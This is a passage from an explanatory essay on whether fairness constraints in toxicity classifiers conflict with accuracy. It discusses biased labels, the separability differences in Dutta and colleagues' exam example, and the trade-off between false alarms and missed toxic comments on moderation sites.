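Real data rarely include a second, unbiased set of labels, so the researchers simulated one. In one experiment, they treated the recorded labels in reoffending data as true and sampled the cases so that both groups had the same reoffending rate. They then added errors that depended on the group and trained classifiers on the faulty labels. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the faulty labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones, and this advantage grew with the number of errors.

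*ABCFair* (2024) found the same reversal in real school performance data with both biased and less biased labels. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the less biased ones. If this holds for toxicity, ranking loss functions by how little overall AUC they lose could favour the wrong one.

#### Evidence that toxicity labels are biased

The best-known evidence concerns dialect. According to the preprint by Gupta and colleagues, Sap and colleagues (2019) found a strong association between African American English and toxic labels in several widely used data sets. Annotators were less likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive when they were told the writer's likely dialect or race. The wording was the same, so at least some of the original labels depended on annotators not having this context.

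*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* points out that context about the speaker can help annotators recognise harmless uses of offensive-looking words, but can also trigger their prejudices and lead them to label harmless conversations as hateful.

AUC also depends on which speech counts as toxic. Surana's plain network had an AUC of 0.940 on Civil Comments but only 0.564 on HateXplain, where hateful posts counted as toxic and merely offensive ones as non-toxic. The two datasets also differ in style, so the definition explains only part of the drop.

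#### Limits of the argument

Wick and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that the groups do not truly differ. When they dropped this assumption, enforcing fairness lowered accuracy even on the true labels when label errors were few, and helped only when they were common enough. The groups in Civil Comments probably do differ. Commenters attack some groups more than others, so a higher toxicity rate for comments about gay people may be accurate. Wick and colleagues also used a different notion of fairness, in which every group receives the same share of positive predictions. For toxicity, this would mean flagging the same share of comments about every group, however often people attack it.

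The evidence on dialect does not apply directly either, because it concerns who wrote a comment, while identity bias concerns whom the comment mentions. Jigsaw's audit of its ratings does not resolve the question, because it covered the Wikipedia data and not Civil Comments.

Label bias also needs a different remedy from selection bias, in which the labels are right but the sample is unrepresentative. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined Wick's experiments and found that reweighting corrects selection bias but not label bias. Zhang and colleagues assume a skewed selection of comments, so their weights would not correct prejudiced labels.

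Selection bias can also make fairness methods overcorrect. When Wick and colleagues left out some positive examples from one group, two methods became unfair to the other group. A method that enforced equal rates on a large, representative set of unlabelled examples avoided this. Civil Comments offers about 1.4 million comments without identity labels, but using them this way would require a classifier to detect the identities.

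A direct test would be to have several annotators with knowledge of the identity group relabel a sample of comments that mention it, then measure the AUC of models trained with each loss function on both sets of labels. If a bias-reducing loss lowers AUC on the old labels but raises it on the new ones, the conflict came from the labels.

### When one group is harder to classify

A conflict can also arise when the labels are correct. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) traces it to differences between groups in separability, or how well the available information distinguishes positive from negative cases. The paper measures separability with Chernoff information, which approximates how quickly the lowest possible error rate shrinks as the distributions of positive and negative cases move apart.

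In their example, an employer uses an exam to find qualified candidates. In group A, unqualified candidates score 1 on average and qualified ones 4. In group B, the averages are 0 and 4. All scores have a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. The Chernoff information is 1.125 for group A and 2 for group B.

The best cut-off is 2.5 for group A, where it rejects 6.7% of qualified candidates, and 2 for group B, where it rejects 2.3%. Lowering group A's cut-off to 2 makes these rates equal, but the employer then accepts 15.9% of group A's unqualified candidates instead of 6.7%, and the group's total error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%. Dutta and colleagues prove that when separability differs between groups, equalising the rate of missed positives always lowers their approximate measure of accuracy for at least one group.

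More information reduces this loss of accuracy. Suppose a second, independent test gives averages of 1 and 2 in group A. The group's lowest error rate falls to 5.7%, or 7.3% if the employer still rejects only 2.3% of qualified candidates. A new feature helps only if it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. In toxicity classification, earlier comments in a conversation might provide that information when a comment's own words are ambiguous.

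Dutta and colleagues also prove that an ideal pair of distributions always exists for which the fair classifier is the most accurate. In the example, this is a world in which group A's unqualified candidates score 0 on average, as group B's do. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal, unbiased data. But the proof constructs distributions to suit the fair classifier, and others would suit it too, so the existence of such distributions is not evidence that real data are biased. A developer could use the same argument to excuse any accuracy lost to a fairness constraint.

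### The choice between false alarms and missed attacks

Once better data and a better network have brought a classifier close to the frontier, the site has to decide which errors it prefers. Giving harmless identity comments a weight of 3 means counting a false alarm on one as three times as bad as a missed attack.

The ideal classifier from the earlier example shows the consequences for 10,000 comments that mention black people, of which about 1,970 are toxic.

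| Decision at a threshold of 0.5 | No correction | Log-odds lowered by 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged | 364 | 59 |
| Toxic comments caught | 808 | 324 |
| Toxic comments missed | 1,161 | 1,645 |

With the correction, the classifier wrongly flags about 300 fewer harmless comments and misses about 480 more toxic ones, but overall AUC changes by only 0.0005. Comparing the two classifiers by overall AUC would therefore hardly show the difference.

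Even if a classifier has equal error rates across groups, the share of flagged comments that are harmless can differ. Suppose a site flags 5% of harmless comments and 60% of toxic ones for every group. With Vaidya's toxicity rates, 25% of the flagged comments about black people would be harmless, compared with 58% of those about Christians. The site could not make these shares equal while keeping error rates equal unless the classifier made no false alarms.

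The right balance between false alarms and missed attacks depends on what happens to a flagged comment. If the site deletes it automatically, a false alarm silences its writer, which is a reason to accept more missed attacks. If a moderator reads it first, a false alarm takes some time and delays the comment, so the site can flag more. The same people can be harmed by both kinds of error. A gay user may have a harmless comment about being gay removed, and may also have to read the insults that a more lenient classifier lets through.
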